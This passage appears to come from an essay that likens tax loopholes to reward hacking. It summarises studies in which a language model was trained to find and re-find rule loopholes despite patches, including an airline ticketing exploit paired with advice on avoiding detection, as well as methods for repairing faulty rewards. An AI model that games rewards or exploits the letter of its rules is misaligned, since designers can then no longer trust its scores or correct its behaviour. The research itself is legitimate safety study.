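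The researchers gave the rules and the scoring rubric to Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight language model, and trained it to write plans that scored well, without asking it to find loopholes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each plan into actions from a hidden list, simulated the outcome and scored it. A plan that broke a rule earned nothing, while a valid one earned more if it beat the best score so far or ranked high among the plans in its batch. After each round, the system wrote a patch for every successful exploit and added it to the rules for the next round.

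On the historical rules, the trained model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the loopholes that officials later closed, and 90.85 percent of its strategies matched a real amendment. Gemini also judged the matches and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 test pairs.

Training explains only part of this result. The original model found 53.75 percent of the historical loopholes when it wrote the same number of plans with no patches to react to. In the invented worlds, this simpler method did better than training, at 60.60 percent versus 52.10 percent. The historical loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have read about some of them before the experiment.

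Liu, Mou and colleagues multiplied the negative scores by factors from 0 to 20, so the penalty for a suspended social media account ranged from 0 to 2,000 points. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit, but the share of loopholes found stayed largely flat, probably because the penalties applied to outcomes such as getting caught, which a plan can avoid by following the letter of the rules. Restraints on the training process also had limited effects. In three high-stakes environments, the strongest restraint, which made the model's plans less varied, reduced the average share of loopholes found from 70 to 57 percent.

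The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five historical environments, and new loopholes kept appearing. The model found 219 in all, from 12 in the rules on basketball salaries to 65 in airline ticketing. The patches did reduce what the exploits earned. Scores peaked early in most environments, and in four of the five no plan passed in the final round. But later plans often kept the old mechanism and changed only the wording to suit the latest patches.

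Airline ticket pricing contains a mismatch much like those in tax law. A flight from Boston to Denver through Chicago may cost less than a flight from Boston to Chicago, so someone going to Chicago can buy the Denver ticket and get off there. One of the model's plans combined this trick with carry-on luggage and advice not to link a frequent-flyer account to the booking. The plan matched nine of the ten historical fixes. Most of those fixes restrict travellers, for example by requiring them to fly every leg in order. Repairing the mismatch itself would mean that the airline no longer charged more for a short trip than for a longer one that includes it.

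Liu, Mou and colleagues write that exploitation persists "unless a patch repairs the reward function itself", though none of their experiments tested repaired rules. Their results support Yin's account of patching, but they cannot show whether a repair would have ended the search for loopholes or opened new ones.

### Repairing the reward itself

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) measured what happens when designers correct a faulty reward in four simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin, managing motorway traffic and watering tomatoes. The insulin reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. The traffic reward was based on average speed, so automated cars blocked an on-ramp to stop other vehicles from merging.

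Their method keeps the faulty reward and adds a learned correction. Each round, it trains an agent on the current reward and compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A judge picks the better behaviour in each pair. If the original reward ranks the pair differently from the judge, the correction is designed to favour lowering the worse behaviour's score over raising the better one's. If the rankings match, it is designed to leave the scores unchanged.

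Agents trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in all four tasks and matched or beat agents trained with every alternative method. One alternative kept the faulty reward but limited how far the agent could depart from the reference policy, so the result is some evidence that repairing a reward works better than restricting the agent. The study did not test a patch that simply banned each exploit, so it does not settle the question that SocioHack left open.

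These experiments simulated the judge using the true reward, with some random error, and real designers have no such judge. The traffic and pandemic repairs held up, but performance on the insulin task deteriorated when training on the repaired reward continued for longer. The method finds errors by observing what the current agent does, so further training may reach errors that earlier agents never exposed. A partial repair can also push an agent towards a worse flaw, as it can push investors towards a worse asset.

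Liu, Sun and Zheng leave the reward uncorrected and train the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward that has a given correlation *r* with the proxy. In effect, the agent maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty's weight is √(1 − *r*²)/*r*, or 0.48 for a correlation of 0.9 and 1.73 for a correlation of 0.5. Across five environments, this produced better worst-case results than an earlier method with a similar penalty. In tax terms, the penalty is a friction because it discourages unfamiliar behaviour without removing the flaw that makes it attractive.

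### Limits of the comparison

Repairing the base is much easier in tax law than in AI training, because economists can define economic income even where nobody can measure it. A lawyer who finds a gain missing from the tax base therefore knows what a repair should add. Designers of AI systems, by contrast, often cannot state the true goal. Wang and colleagues point out that human preferences are costly to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that qualities such as truthfulness are hard to define simply. A potential-based bonus is safe only relative to a goal that someone has already written down, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to infer the goal from comparisons.

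Many tax trades also need another party, whose own tax bill and bargaining power limit the gain, and implicit taxes can absorb part of the saving. The bicycle agent needs no counterparty, and without discounting, it gets as much reward for its hundredth lap as for its first. A small error in a reward may therefore do more damage than a small error in a tax. But designers can change a reward and retrain the agent without asking a legislature or protecting people who relied on the old rules.

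Finally, legislators create many tax mismatches on purpose, such as the fast deductions for drilling, and fully repairing them would end those incentives. No designer wants a grader to favour padding, so correcting it requires only better measurement. Designers do add some bonuses deliberately to speed up learning, but they can use potentials, which guide an agent towards a goal without changing which policy is best. Legislators have no such option, because a drilling deduction serves its purpose only if it changes investment decisions.
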